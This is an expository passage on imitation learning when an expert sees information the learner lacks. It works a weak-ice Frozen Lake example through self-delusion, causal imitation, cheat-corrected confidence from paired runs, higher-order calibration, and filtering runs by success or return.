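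With recorded runs, this training breaks down as soon as the model chooses a different action from the expert. Suppose the weak ice was at (3,2), so the expert first moved up, but the model in training goes right. The rest of that run no longer applies. The model can't switch to a run that began with "right", because in all of those the weak ice was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and observations. Making progress requires assumptions about what is hidden, or data with more structure, such as the pairs of expert runs that one kind of trajectory generator learns from.

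### Repeating the first choice

In longer tasks, self-delusion can make a learner ignore its own failures. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a five-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms that pay out with different probabilities. The best arm paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knew which arm was best and chose it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent.

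Suppose a learner imitating this expert starts with arm 3, which isn't the best, and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is a bad arm as if it is the best, so it should divide the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 3. But a learner that treats its own choice as the expert's also counts that choice as evidence. The expert picks arm 3 six times as often when it is the best arm as when another arm is. The learner therefore multiplies the odds by $6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$, so they double even though the attempt failed.

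In three runs of 20 rounds, the learner that made this mistake settled on a different arm each time: arm 3, arm 2 and the best arm. The learner that treated its actions as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of each run.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem over 2,000 rounds, varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. They compared off-policy imitation, which learns only from the expert's runs, with on-policy imitation, which also uses the learner's own interaction with the environment. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it chose an arm at random in the first round and repeated it indefinitely, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. When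 it latched, it was right in only one episode out of five, the same as guessing.

A small change in the settings could determine whether the off-policy learner succeeds or fails. In the arithmetic above, if the feedback were right 95 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, a failure would count against arm 3 by a factor of 19. The combined factor would be 6/19, and the learner would move on to another arm.

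A more reliable expert makes latching worse. If the expert chose the best arm 99 percent of the time and each of the others 0.25 percent of the time, then each time the learner chose an arm, it would multiply the odds that this arm was the best, relative to any other arm, by 396. Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes.

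A similar effect appeared in a simulated running robot with a hidden target speed. The expert knew the target, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its average reward, even though the history should have helped it work out the target. DAgger showed no such sharp decline with the same history.

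### When the first clue is the fall

In the bandit task, a wrong choice wastes one round and gives the learner information. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy imitation similarly requires that the history eventually reveal what is hidden and that the learner be able to recover from its early mistakes. Even then, the guarantee concerns average performance over a very long episode, so early mistakes don't count.

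Weak-ice Frozen Lake has neither feature. The learner finds the patch only by stepping on it, which ends the episode. This is why DAgger could recover in the bandit task but not on the lake.

A safe step does provide a little information. Before the first move, the chance of weak ice on the direct route is 3/9. After a safe step onto (3,2), the patch is in one of the eight other interior cells, and the chance that it lies ahead in row 3 is 2/8. After a second safe step, onto (3,3), that chance is 1/7.

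A learner that used this information correctly would still turn back at (3,3). Going on earns 16 with probability 6/7 and −102 with probability 1/7, an average of about −0.9. Returning to the start over the two cells now known to be solid and then walking around the edge earns 0. Turning back is slightly better even with only one uncertain cell left, and not setting out would have been better still.

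The learner can also see a hazard before the accident but too late to avoid it. Warrington and colleagues built a driving simulation in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The expert knows whether the child is there and slows down only if it is. The learner relies on a front-facing camera, so it can't see the child until the child runs out. Because it copies the expert's average behaviour, it approaches too fast and often can't stop in time. A2D learned to avoid collisions, though it took longer to train than plain imitation.

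Sometimes the learner could find out about the hazard safely, but the expert never shows it how. In another of Warrington and colleagues' gridworlds, the goal is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. Pressing a button reveals which is which. The expert already knows, so it doesn't press the button, and the learner copies it. The learner then picks a door and averages a reward of −54, although it could have earned 2 by pressing the button first.

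*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this need to gather information by using extra sensors, available only during training, to teach robots to search for objects. Like IQL, the method clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher $A$, which is how much better an action is than the behaviour policy's average in that situation. The method uses the extra sensors to estimate $A$, but the policy acts without them. It outperformed earlier approaches on eight tasks in which a robot arm had to find or handle objects.

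This would not help a learner that has only expert runs on the lake, even if the extra data included the position of the patch. Given that position, the expert always takes the same action, so each recorded action is exactly as good as the expert's average and every $A$ is zero. Every action then gets the same weight, which is ordinary cloning. Hu and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the behaviour policy had no more information than the learner. Their training data included imperfect demonstrations, and their robots could practise afterwards.

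### When an informed expert is still worth copying

Despite these failures, imitating an expert with extra information is common in robotics and often works. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines when it works, comparing imitation of an expert who sees the full state with reinforcement learning from recent observations alone.

Their analysis depends on how well the learner can work out the hidden state. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability that a perfect reasoner with the learner's history would give to state $s$ at step $t$, the decodability error is

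$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \max_s b_t(s)\,\big],$$

the chance that the reasoner's best guess is wrong. If this error is small at every step, an ideal imitator does almost as well as the expert.

Song and colleagues then study environments where each observation has a probability $\delta$ of being misleading and otherwise identifies the state. If actions have predictable results, the evidence accumulates, and the ideal imitator's loss is at most proportional to $\delta$ however long the episode lasts. If the results are random, old evidence goes out of date. In the worst case, the difference between the expert's runs and the imitator's grows with episode length, and a longer history doesn't reduce it.

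Experiments with simulated walking robots were consistent with this. Without randomness in the robots' movements, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the easiest task but did worse on the harder ones. As Song and colleagues added more random noise to the movements, reinforcement learning overtook imitation.

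Movement in weak-ice Frozen Lake is predictable, but the decodability error is 8/9 at the start. A learner that walks around the edge gets no new information, so the error stays at 8/9. Even a safe direct crossing leaves six possible positions for the weak patch, so the error falls only to 5/6. Imitation would work if the image showed weak ice in a different colour, as it does in the easier version of the task that Warrington and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

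Song and colleagues also found that the best expert to copy isn't always the best performer. They trained several experts with different amounts of noise for robots that had to walk with a moderate amount. Some experts trained with more noise than the robots would face produced better imitators than the expert trained for the actual conditions, by a large margin for a humanoid robot and a modest one for a robot dog. They attribute this to noise teaching an expert to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the learner confuses them. They regard this as a lightweight version of methods like A2D. Like those methods, it requires control over the expert's training, and their imitators learned in a simulator.

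### Causal imitation from recorded runs

Some methods try to handle confounding using only a fixed set of expert runs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert saw from noise that neither the expert nor the learner saw. In the paper's example, an airline's experts set prices using their knowledge of seasonal demand, and fluctuating operating costs add noise to those prices.

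The noise can mislead a cloned policy because it affects both the recorded states and the recorded actions. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from more than $k$ steps ago is independent of the current noise, so the history up to that point can help predict the current state but does not contain the current noise. Their algorithm uses this older history to separate the expert's intended action from the noise, a technique economists call instrumental variable regression.

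The method outperformed cloning and an earlier causal method in a simulated pricing task and three simulated robot tasks, with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each. Its advantage shrank as $k$ increased, because older history is less informative about the present. The method requires that the noise simply adds to the action and that the designer knows $k$ or an upper limit on it.

For facts that only the expert saw, the method's target is

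$$\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the learner's history and $u_t$ is what the expert alone could see. This is again the expert's action averaged over what the learner can't see, so on weak-ice Frozen Lake it would lead the learner across the ice. Shao and colleagues' bound on the loss reflects this:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\big(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\big).$$

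$J$ is the expected total reward, $T$ is the episode length and $\varepsilon$ is the learning error. The constants $c$ and $\nu$ depend on the noise and on how informative the older history is. $\delta$ measures how much of what the expert saw cannot be inferred from the learner's history. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, use a diagram of what causes what in the environment to determine which observations the learner can safely use. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the expert's runs, the compass reading correlates with certain turns, but the correlation fails when the wind changes, so a learner that relies on the compass steers into walls. The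 diagram shows that the learner should ignore the compass and use the robot's position and joint angles.

Their algorithms averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost always failed. But these algorithms also learn from runs they collect themselves. Cloning with the same causal diagram needs only the expert's runs, and it did worse as the tasks grew longer. It reached 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2 percent in a large one, and 30.8 percent when a humanoid robot had to cross a medium maze.

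In the maze, the robot can ignore the misleading instrument and still find its way using the remaining observations. On weak-ice Frozen Lake, the learner sees only its own position, so it has no such instrument to ignore, and no choice of observations removes the patch's influence on both the expert's moves and their outcomes. Even with a complete and correct causal diagram, the learner could conclude only that it can't match this expert. To choose the edge instead, it would also need to know how likely the weak ice is to be in its way and how bad a fall would be, and the expert's runs record neither.

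## Can a trajectory generator tell which of its paths depend on what it does not know?

A trajectory generator produces whole paths instead of single moves. If it learns from the expert on weak-ice Frozen Lake and isn't given the weak ice's position, it will copy the expert's crossings, and some of them will hit the weak ice. Its probabilities don't show which paths carry this risk. Suppose it gives a path a probability of 1/3. The expert may take that path a third of the time wherever the weak ice is, in which case the path is safe. Or the expert may always take it when the weak ice is in three of the nine possible positions and never when it is in the other six, in which case the path may be unsafe for those six.

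*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by changing the data so that the expert crosses each lake twice, with the weak ice in the same place both times.

### Two runs across the same ice

The last section described two experts whose single runs look identical. One detours from row 3 only to avoid weak ice, while the other does so equally often but at random, on a lake that has none. Pairs of runs tell them apart:

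| Pair of runs | Expert who avoids weak ice | Expert who detours at random |
|---|---|---|
| both straight | 6/9 | 4/9 |
| one straight, one detour | 0 | 4/9 |
| both detour | 3/9 | 1/9 |

Johnson and colleagues train a generator on such pairs in the usual way, by raising the probability it gives to the recorded data. Its input is the learner's view of the lake, followed by the first run and then the second, so it can use the first run when predicting the second.

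If the expert detours at random, the second run goes straight with probability 2/3 whatever happened in the first. If the expert detours to avoid weak ice, a straight first run shows that row 3 is clear, so the probability of a straight second run rises from 2/3 to 1. A generator whose input omits the weak ice therefore has to copy from the first run to predict the second well. If its input included the weak ice, copying would not improve its predictions.

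Johnson and colleagues call this copying "cheating", as when a student looks at a neighbour's answer. An expert does not need to copy, so the amount of copying shows how much information the model lacks.

To make this exact, let $p$ be the expert's probability of taking a particular path $y$ when the weak ice is in a particular place, and let $\mathbb{E}$ average over the possible places. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities equal the true average over the cases it does not tell apart. All lakes with a hidden patch look the same to the generator, so a calibrated one gives path $y$ the probability $\mathbb{E}[p]$. Once the position of the ice is fixed, the two runs are independent, so both take path $y$ with probability $p^2$. For runs $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, a generator calibrated on pairs therefore has

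$$P(Y_1 = y) = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad P(Y_1 = y,\, Y_2 = y) = \mathbb{E}[p^2].$$

Subtracting the square of the first number from the second gives the variance of $p$, which measures how much the expert's use of the path depends on the hidden patch. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if its averages, variances and covariances are all correct. They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated on single runs.

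A more common way to look for missing information is to train several models and see where they disagree. That wouldn't work on this lake, because with enough runs every model would learn the same average. Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They compared the error each method implied for its own predictions with the actual error, measured against the true share of people choosing each label. Eight networks trained separately implied an average squared error of 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, they still implied 0.014, but the actual error was 0.148. The better of two models trained on pairs of labels predicted errors of 0.054 on the original images and 0.153 on the scrambled ones, close to its actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150.

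### Cheat-corrected confidence

The variance is awkward to use for whole paths, since each exact path has a small probability. Johnson and colleagues use a ratio instead, the cheat-corrected confidence:

$$C(y) = \frac{P(Y_1 = y)}{P(Y_2 = y \mid Y_1 = y)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}.$$

This ratio is the probability the model gives a path, divided by the probability it gives the same path after being shown it as an example of an expert's path. Computing it means scoring the path twice with the same model. The designer needs pairs of expert runs for training, but no expert once the agent is deployed.

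If the expert leaves row 3 only when weak ice is directly ahead, the generator gives the first move of a straight crossing a probability of 8/9, because the weak ice blocks that move in one of nine possible positions. The next two moves have probabilities of 7/8 and 6/7, and the last is certain, so the whole crossing has probability 2/3. When a straight crossing has already been entered as the first run, every move has probability 1. $C$ is therefore 2/3, and each step onto untested ice accounts for part of the shortfall from 1.

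The second score treats the generator's own path as evidence about the ice. This is the error that causes self-delusion, but here it is deliberate, and the ratio measures how large it is.

The ratio also limits the risk. Let $I$ be 1 for positions of the weak ice where the expert might take the path, and 0 where the expert never would. Since $p$ is zero whenever $I$ is, $p = pI$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

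$$\mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathbb{E}[pI]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[I^2] = \mathbb{E}[p^2]\,P(p > 0).$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ gives $C \le P(p>0)$, or

$$P(p = 0) \le 1 - C.$$

The chance that the expert would never take the path is at most $1-C$. If the expert never steps on weak ice, the expert would never take a path that hits the patch, so the chance of a fall is also at most $1-C$. Johnson and colleagues reach the same bound through Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average.

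They describe three ways to use the bound with a risk limit $\beta$. The agent can:

- generate one path and decline to act if $1-C$ is above $\beta$;
- keep generating until a path passes;
- take the most probable path among those that pass.

If the model is calibrated, at most a fraction $\beta$ of the accepted paths are ones the expert would never take. This holds for any method of generating paths whose only information about the lake is the model's output.

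The size of the lake matters too, because the limit is a tolerated risk for each path and rules out every path into the lake only when hazards are common enough. With nine equally likely positions for the patch, a path that enters any of the interior cells is impossible for the expert in at least one of them. Its $C$ is then at most 8/9, so a calibrated model with a limit of 0.05 rejects every path that enters the lake. If the patch had 100 possible positions, a crossing through three of them could have a $C$ of 0.97. The model would accept that path, and the agent would fall 3 percent of the time.

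### The Frozen Lake experiment

Johnson and colleagues tested this on weak-ice Frozen Lake with new rewards. Reaching the goal earns 40 points. Each step onto the border loses 3 points, each step onto the eight outer cells of the lake loses 5, and a step onto the centre cell loses 10. Crossing the centre earns $40 - 5 - 10 - 5 = 20$, and walking around the lake earns $40 - 7 \times 3 = 19$.

The experts are computer-generated. For each position of the weak ice, Johnson and colleagues computed a soft-optimal policy, which chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best:

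$$\pi_E(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/2.5}.$$

The experts choose an action about 37 percent as often as another whose Q-value is 2.5 points higher. The Q-values include a bonus for varied behaviour. Stepping on the weak ice or off the grid has a reward of $-\infty$, so the experts never do either.

The result depends on this variety. The experts discount later rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the four-move crossing worth 11.1 and the eight-move walk around worth 3.5. A strictly optimal expert would never walk around, because a shorter way across is always open. A generator trained on that expert would produce no safe paths, and a filter could only reject everything. The soft-optimal experts walk around often enough for the generator to learn that route.

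The generator was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 85 million parameters. Its input began with a list of the 25 cells, which marked the weak patch in half of the training examples and put a question mark on all nine lake cells in the other half. Two expert runs of up to 16 steps followed the list. No expert run touched weak ice, so the model never trained on a fall.

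When the patch was visible, the generated paths resembled the expert's, and the most probable one crossed the lake. When the patch was hidden, paths across the lake had much lower values of $C$ than similar paths with the patch visible. Johnson and colleagues then applied two of their methods, accepting a path only if $|1-C|$ was at most 0.05. The first method generated paths until one passed. The second generated 6,400 paths and took the most probable of those that passed. Both methods led the agent around the lake.

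The model picked out the safe route even though the data recorded no accidents and nothing identified the lake as dangerous. Cloning the same experts could not do this. But the evidence consists of plotted paths. Johnson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and give no fall rate, average reward or share of paths rejected. They could have calculated a fall rate by checking the accepted paths against all nine positions.

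The test was also easy in that the model had only ten possible inputs, nine with the patch marked and one with it hidden. The start, goal and border never moved. Training used 50,000 batches of 512 pairs, or 25.6 million pairs, and about half of them had the patch hidden. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a map the model hadn't trained on.

Even so, the filter sometimes rejects safe paths in the plots where the patch is visible. A perfectly calibrated model would give every path a $C$ of exactly 1 there, because its predictions would match the expert's probabilities, so these rejections must come from errors in the model.

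### A safe path that fails the test

A perfect model can reject safe paths too. The table compares three paths on a lake where the patch is hidden, using made-up probabilities for the expert. One of them, the corner cut, follows the border except for a shortcut through (2,2), the lake cell nearest the top left corner.

| Path | Expert's probability | $\mathbb{E}[p]$ | $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ | $C$ | True chance of weak ice |
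|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight crossing | $q$ in six positions, 0 in three | $2q/3$ | $2q^2/3$ | 0.67 | 33% |
| corner cut | $q$ in eight positions, 0 in one | $8q/9$ | $8q^2/9$ | 0.89 | 11% |
| border path | 0.2 in six positions, 0.5 in three | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0 |

For the two paths that enter the lake, $1-C$ equals the chance of hitting weak ice. Johnson and colleagues note that the bound is exact in such cases, where $p$ is either zero or a single fixed value.

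The border path never touches the lake, but the expert takes it more often when weak ice blocks row 3. The filter rejects this path because $p$ varies, although $p$ is never zero. Raising the limit to 0.2 would admit the border path, but also the corner cut, which scores higher despite an 11 percent chance of a fall.

The ratio can be rewritten as

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(p)/\mathbb{E}[p]^2},$$

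so a path passes at 0.05 only if the standard deviation of $p$ is less than about 23 percent of its average. If the model in the experiment was well calibrated, the experts must have used the accepted border paths almost equally often wherever the ice was weak. An expert with a stronger habit of saving the long way round for bad days would have left the agent with nothing.

### More than two runs

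More runs over the same ice can separate the border path from the corner cut. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory from pairs to groups of $k$ labels for the same input. It proves that a model calibrated on these groups gives good estimates of $\mathbb{E}[p], \mathbb{E}[p^2], \dots, \mathbb{E}[p^k]$ for a yes-or-no label, such as whether the expert takes a given path.

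Those averages can tighten the bound. Take any polynomial $f(p)$ that equals 1 at $p=0$ and is never negative between 0 and 1. Its average can't be smaller than the chance that $p$ is zero. Pairs allow polynomials up to $p^2$, and the best of these gives back $1-C$. With four runs per lake, one can use

$$f(p) = (1-5p)^2(1-2p)^2,$$

which is zero at both 0.2 and 0.5, the only values $p$ takes for the border path. Its average is therefore zero, which proves that the expert might take the path wherever the weak ice is. Three runs per lake would reduce the bound for this path only from 18 to 13 percent. For the straight crossing, no number of runs can bring the bound below 33 percent, because that is the true risk.

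This requires a lot of data. Even a designer who already had the right polynomial would need about 40,000 groups of four runs to estimate its average to within 0.05 (two standard errors). Rarer paths require even more, because if the expert takes an exact path 1 percent of the time, all four runs in a group will follow it about once in 100 million groups.

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups their method needs can grow as the number of possible labels to the power $k$, which is prohibitive if every path is a separate label. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the run stays on the border, needs far fewer groups, because $k$ answers have only $k+1$ possible totals.

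Their method can also start from an existing model. It sorts inputs into groups by the model's prediction, then uses a separate set of repeated labels to learn how the true probabilities vary within each group. On CIFAR-10H, its estimates of how much people disagree about an image became more accurate as $k$ grew, and were clearly better with larger groups of labels than with pairs. They did not test it on trajectories.

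### Does the score measure safety?

$C$ measures how well the model has learned the expert's probability of taking a path. It indicates safety only because this expert avoids weak ice, and it can make a safe path look unsafe or an unsafe path look safe.

Suppose someone tosses a coin before each pair of runs to decide whether to tell the expert to walk around the top or the bottom of the lake. Both routes are safe, but the expert takes each one with probability 1 on half the lakes and 0 on the rest, so $C$ is 1/2 for both. The generator doesn't receive the instruction, and the filter rejects every path the expert takes.

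The 10-point puddle from the last section causes the same problem. The expert detours around the puddle just as it does around a hole, so $C$ is the same for both. A filter with a limit of 0.05 would therefore stop a learner that should walk straight across the puddle.

The more dangerous error occurs when the expert is sometimes careless. On a lake where an agent that walks over weak ice is penalized but can carry on, an expert might cross straight with probability 0.5 when row 3 is clear and 0.4 when it isn't. Then $\mathbb{E}[p]$ is 0.467, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ is 0.22, and $C$ is 0.99. The crossing passes easily, although it hits weak ice one time in three. The bound still holds, because the expert might take this path on any lake, but it is no longer a bound on accidents.

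Johnson and colleagues call an output that the real process would never produce a "statistical hallucination", and they count an unsafe action as one only where the expert would avoid it. They also point out that the method may report uncertainty about parts of an answer that are irrelevant to the task, because it has no information about which parts matter.

### What counts as a pair

The two runs in a pair must share the hidden hazard and be independent in everything else. Johnson and colleagues see this as an advantage because the designer can specify by example what counts as missing information. The model might lack anything the two runs share, while differences between them count as ordinary variation.

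A mistake in collecting the data therefore also changes what the score measures. If the paired runs come from different episodes, with the weak ice in different places, the first run gives no information about the second, so a calibrated model gives a path the same probability both times. $C$ is then 1 for every path, and the filter accepts the straight crossing with its 33 percent risk. If the second expert instead follows the first expert's footprints, paths repeat for a reason unrelated to the ice, and $C$ falls even for safe paths.

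Good pairs are easy to get from a simulator, which can reset the lake with the patch in the same place. A log of driving or medical treatment usually has only one run for each situation. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. So although the method is offline in the sense that the agent takes no actions while it learns, most existing datasets don't contain the pairs it needs.

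### When the model is miscalibrated

Everything so far assumes calibrated predictions about pairs of whole paths, and a real network only approximates them. Johnson and colleagues ran their larger test of this on statements about the digits of π. They trained a transformer with 19 million parameters on pairs of true statements about the same digit, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. They then generated 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits.

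The model had learned the 236th digit, and the statement that it is eight had a $C$ of 1.0. For the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, $C$ was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.094 for the statement that it is spelled "seven". If all ten digits were equally likely, the right values would be 0.5 and 0.1. The share of all statements that were false was usually slightly below $1-C$, as the bound requires. When the same share of statements was kept, filtering by $C$ left no more false ones than ranking by probability or by agreement among repeated samples.

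Some values of $C$ were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In one case, the model generated the false statement that the name of the 236th digit has eight letters. It gave this statement a low probability the first time and an even lower one the second time, so $C$ was about 15,000. Statements that scored between 1 and 2 were usually true, but most of those with extremely high scores were false.

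This is why the Frozen Lake experiment used $|1-C|$. A filter that only required $1-C$ to be small would accept a score of 15,000, because $1-C$ would be far below zero. A generator that stepped onto visible weak ice through a rare error could get such a score.

Scores near 1 can also be wrong, and the absolute value doesn't catch those errors. A poorly trained network that has not learned to use the first run gives a path the same probability both times, as happens with badly paired data. Its $C$ is then 1 everywhere, so every path passes the filter and the agent can look safer than it is.

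A designer can look for this with pairs held back from training. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 for runs that go straight across and 0 for runs that don't, and let $\hat p$ be the model's predicted probability of going straight. Because the runs are independent for a given position of the ice,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1 - \hat p)(Y_2 - \hat p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - \hat p)^2\big].$$

The left side uses only recorded runs, while the right side is the model's squared error in estimating a probability that nobody observes. The average is 2/9 for the expert who avoids weak ice, with $\hat p = 2/3$, and zero for the expert who detours at random. If a model reports a variance near zero for the first expert, the held-back pairs will show that the variance is too low.

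Johnson and colleagues build on this identity to correct a miscalibrated model's error estimates for yes-or-no outcomes. This gives a range for the true probability that is valid for most inputs, whatever process produced the data. Earlier work had shown that useful ranges of this kind are impossible in general with only one label per input.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) studied how many pairs such a check needs. They add a little random noise to the model's reported average and variance, which smooths the relation between the reported and true values enough to fit it with polynomials. The error in measuring miscalibration then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

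The fitted polynomials can also correct the model. In one test, Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained 20 networks, so the variance among their predictions correlated only 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the average calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

Their guarantee covers yes-or-no labels and the version of the model with noise added. On the lake, it could support a check on whether the model correctly predicts runs that enter row 3. It doesn't cover $C$ for a complete path, which depends on the probability of one exact sequence among thousands.

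### When no path passes

A filter can choose only among the paths a generator produces. In the original version of weak-ice Frozen Lake, where the expert never walks around the edge, every generated path enters the lake and a calibrated model rejects them all. An agent that generates paths until one passes would never stop, while one that looks for the most probable acceptable path would find none and decline to act.

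On the lake, the agent can decline to act and stay safely at the start. It earns nothing, which is slightly worse than walking around the edge but much better than imitating the expert. A car already moving towards a parked truck has no such option, because doing nothing is also risky. The designer has to supply a fallback, and neither the expert's runs nor the score can establish that it is safe.

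## Is it enough to keep only the trajectories that ended safely?

Johnson and colleagues' filter needs pairs of expert runs across the same ice. A simpler filter needs only each run's outcome. It discards every run that ended in a hole and leaves the rest for training. A designer can also apply it after training by accepting only generated paths that end safely. This works when every move has a predictable result. On slippery ice, a careless run can end safely by luck, and the filter keeps it because the remaining data can't be used to distinguish it from a careful one.

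### When every move has one result

In the earlier example on calm ice, a policy cloned from runs A and B falls on half its visits to (3,3), while a policy cloned from run B alone never falls. The difference arises because run A moved from (3,3) into a hole.

The same is true of any dataset if each action in a cell always has the same result and the holes don't move. Every move in a surviving run led to a safe cell and will lead there again. A clone that makes only those moves can't enter a hole, even if it joins the start of one run to the end of another. This argument fails in weak-ice Frozen Lake because a crossing that was safe in one episode may hit the patch in the next.

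The filter also wastes data. Discarding run A removes its direct route to (3,3), which Q-learning would have joined to the end of run B.

### Lucky survivors

Suppose an agent has two routes to the goal. The short route crosses slippery ice, where the agent survives with probability 2/3 and then earns 0.9. A fall earns nothing, so the short route earns 0.6 on average. The long route always earns 0.7. The dataset contains 300 runs on each route, and 100 of the short ones end in a fall.

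Once the filter removes those 100 runs, every remaining short run earned 0.9 and every long run earned 0.7. The short route now looks perfectly safe and better paid. How much harm this does depends on what the learner does with the data:

| Learner | Chance of taking the short route | Fall rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clones all runs | 50% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| clones the survivors | 40% | 13.3% | 0.66 |
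| learns values from all runs | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| learns values from the survivors | 100% | 33.3% | 0.60 |

Keeping only the safe runs helps cloning a little, because it removes a third of the runs on the short route and the clone then takes that route less often. But it stops value learning from finding the best route, which it finds when trained on all the runs. More runs wouldn't change either result, because every remaining run on the short route would still have a return of 0.9.

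The same problem arises in the corridor cell (2,3) of Gym Frozen Lake, where aiming down is twice as risky as aiming left. In the trajectories that ended safely, aiming down always leads straight to (3,3), while aiming left sends the agent back up half the time. A value learner trained only on these trajectories therefore learns a higher value for aiming down.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the small gain from cloning is general. If the learner copies exactly what the behaviour policy did in its successful runs, its success rate can't fall below that policy's. At each state, the relative gain from the new choice of action is

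$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)]^2},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$, and the average and variance are over the behaviour policy's choices. In the example, success means survival, and the two routes have survival rates of 2/3 and 1. The formula gives 0.04, so survival rises by 4 percent of its original value, from 83.3 to 86.7 percent.

Copying only the successful trajectories can improve the policy very little. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. If the behaviour policy uses them equally, copying its successes closes only 1 percent of the gap to the best policy. The size of the gain also measures how far the copied policy moves from the original, so a designer can estimate the gain by comparing the two policies, without new trials.

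This guarantee is relative to the behaviour policy, not the filtered record. The clone in the example falls in 13.3 percent of episodes, although its training data contain no falls. Russo writes that imitation copies the successful actions but "cannot re-create the luck" that made them succeed.

### Asking for a good outcome

A designer can train on all the runs, including the poor ones, by labeling each with its outcome and then specifying a good outcome when the agent runs. *Decision Transformer* (2021) made this approach popular. It trains a transformer to predict the recorded actions in sequences that give the total reward still to come, the state and the action at each step. At deployment, the designer enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent receives it.

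On Gym Frozen Lake, a run's undiscounted return is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so asking for 1 has the same target as cloning only the successful runs. With more varied rewards, the designer can ask for more than mere success, and this is riskier. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the learned policy is

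$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ is the target return. The policy favours actions that often preceded that return in the data, whatever else those actions led to.

In the two-route example, a third of all runs earned 0.9, and all of them took the short route. Asking for 0.9 therefore selects the short route with probability $0.5 \times \tfrac23 / \tfrac13 = 1$. The agent then falls a third of the time and averages 0.6, less than it would average by copying the whole dataset. Asking for 0.7 would select the long route, but the designer would need to know that 0.7 was the best average available.

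Sometimes no target helps. Suppose a good action succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the other 90 percent. Successful runs of each action then make up 9 percent of the data. Targeting success therefore selects each action half the time and succeeds 50 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed 90 percent of the time.

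Setting a minimum return is also risky. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, where 99 had highly variable rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably earned about 0.9. Keeping only runs above a moderately high threshold helped identify the reliable action. When the threshold was too high, the filter favoured the variable actions because they produced more of the extreme rewards, and the resulting policy did worse than the original.

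### When is it valid?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which asking for a return works. Let an episode last $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that an action has anything other than its usual result, and let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded runs from the start that achieve the target. If the target falls by each reward received, then

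$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \le \epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha + 2\right)H^2.$$

On calm ice, $\epsilon$ is zero, so an ideal learner achieves any return that appears in the data for its starting cell. On the slippery lake, $\epsilon$ is 2/3, and the bound is larger than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

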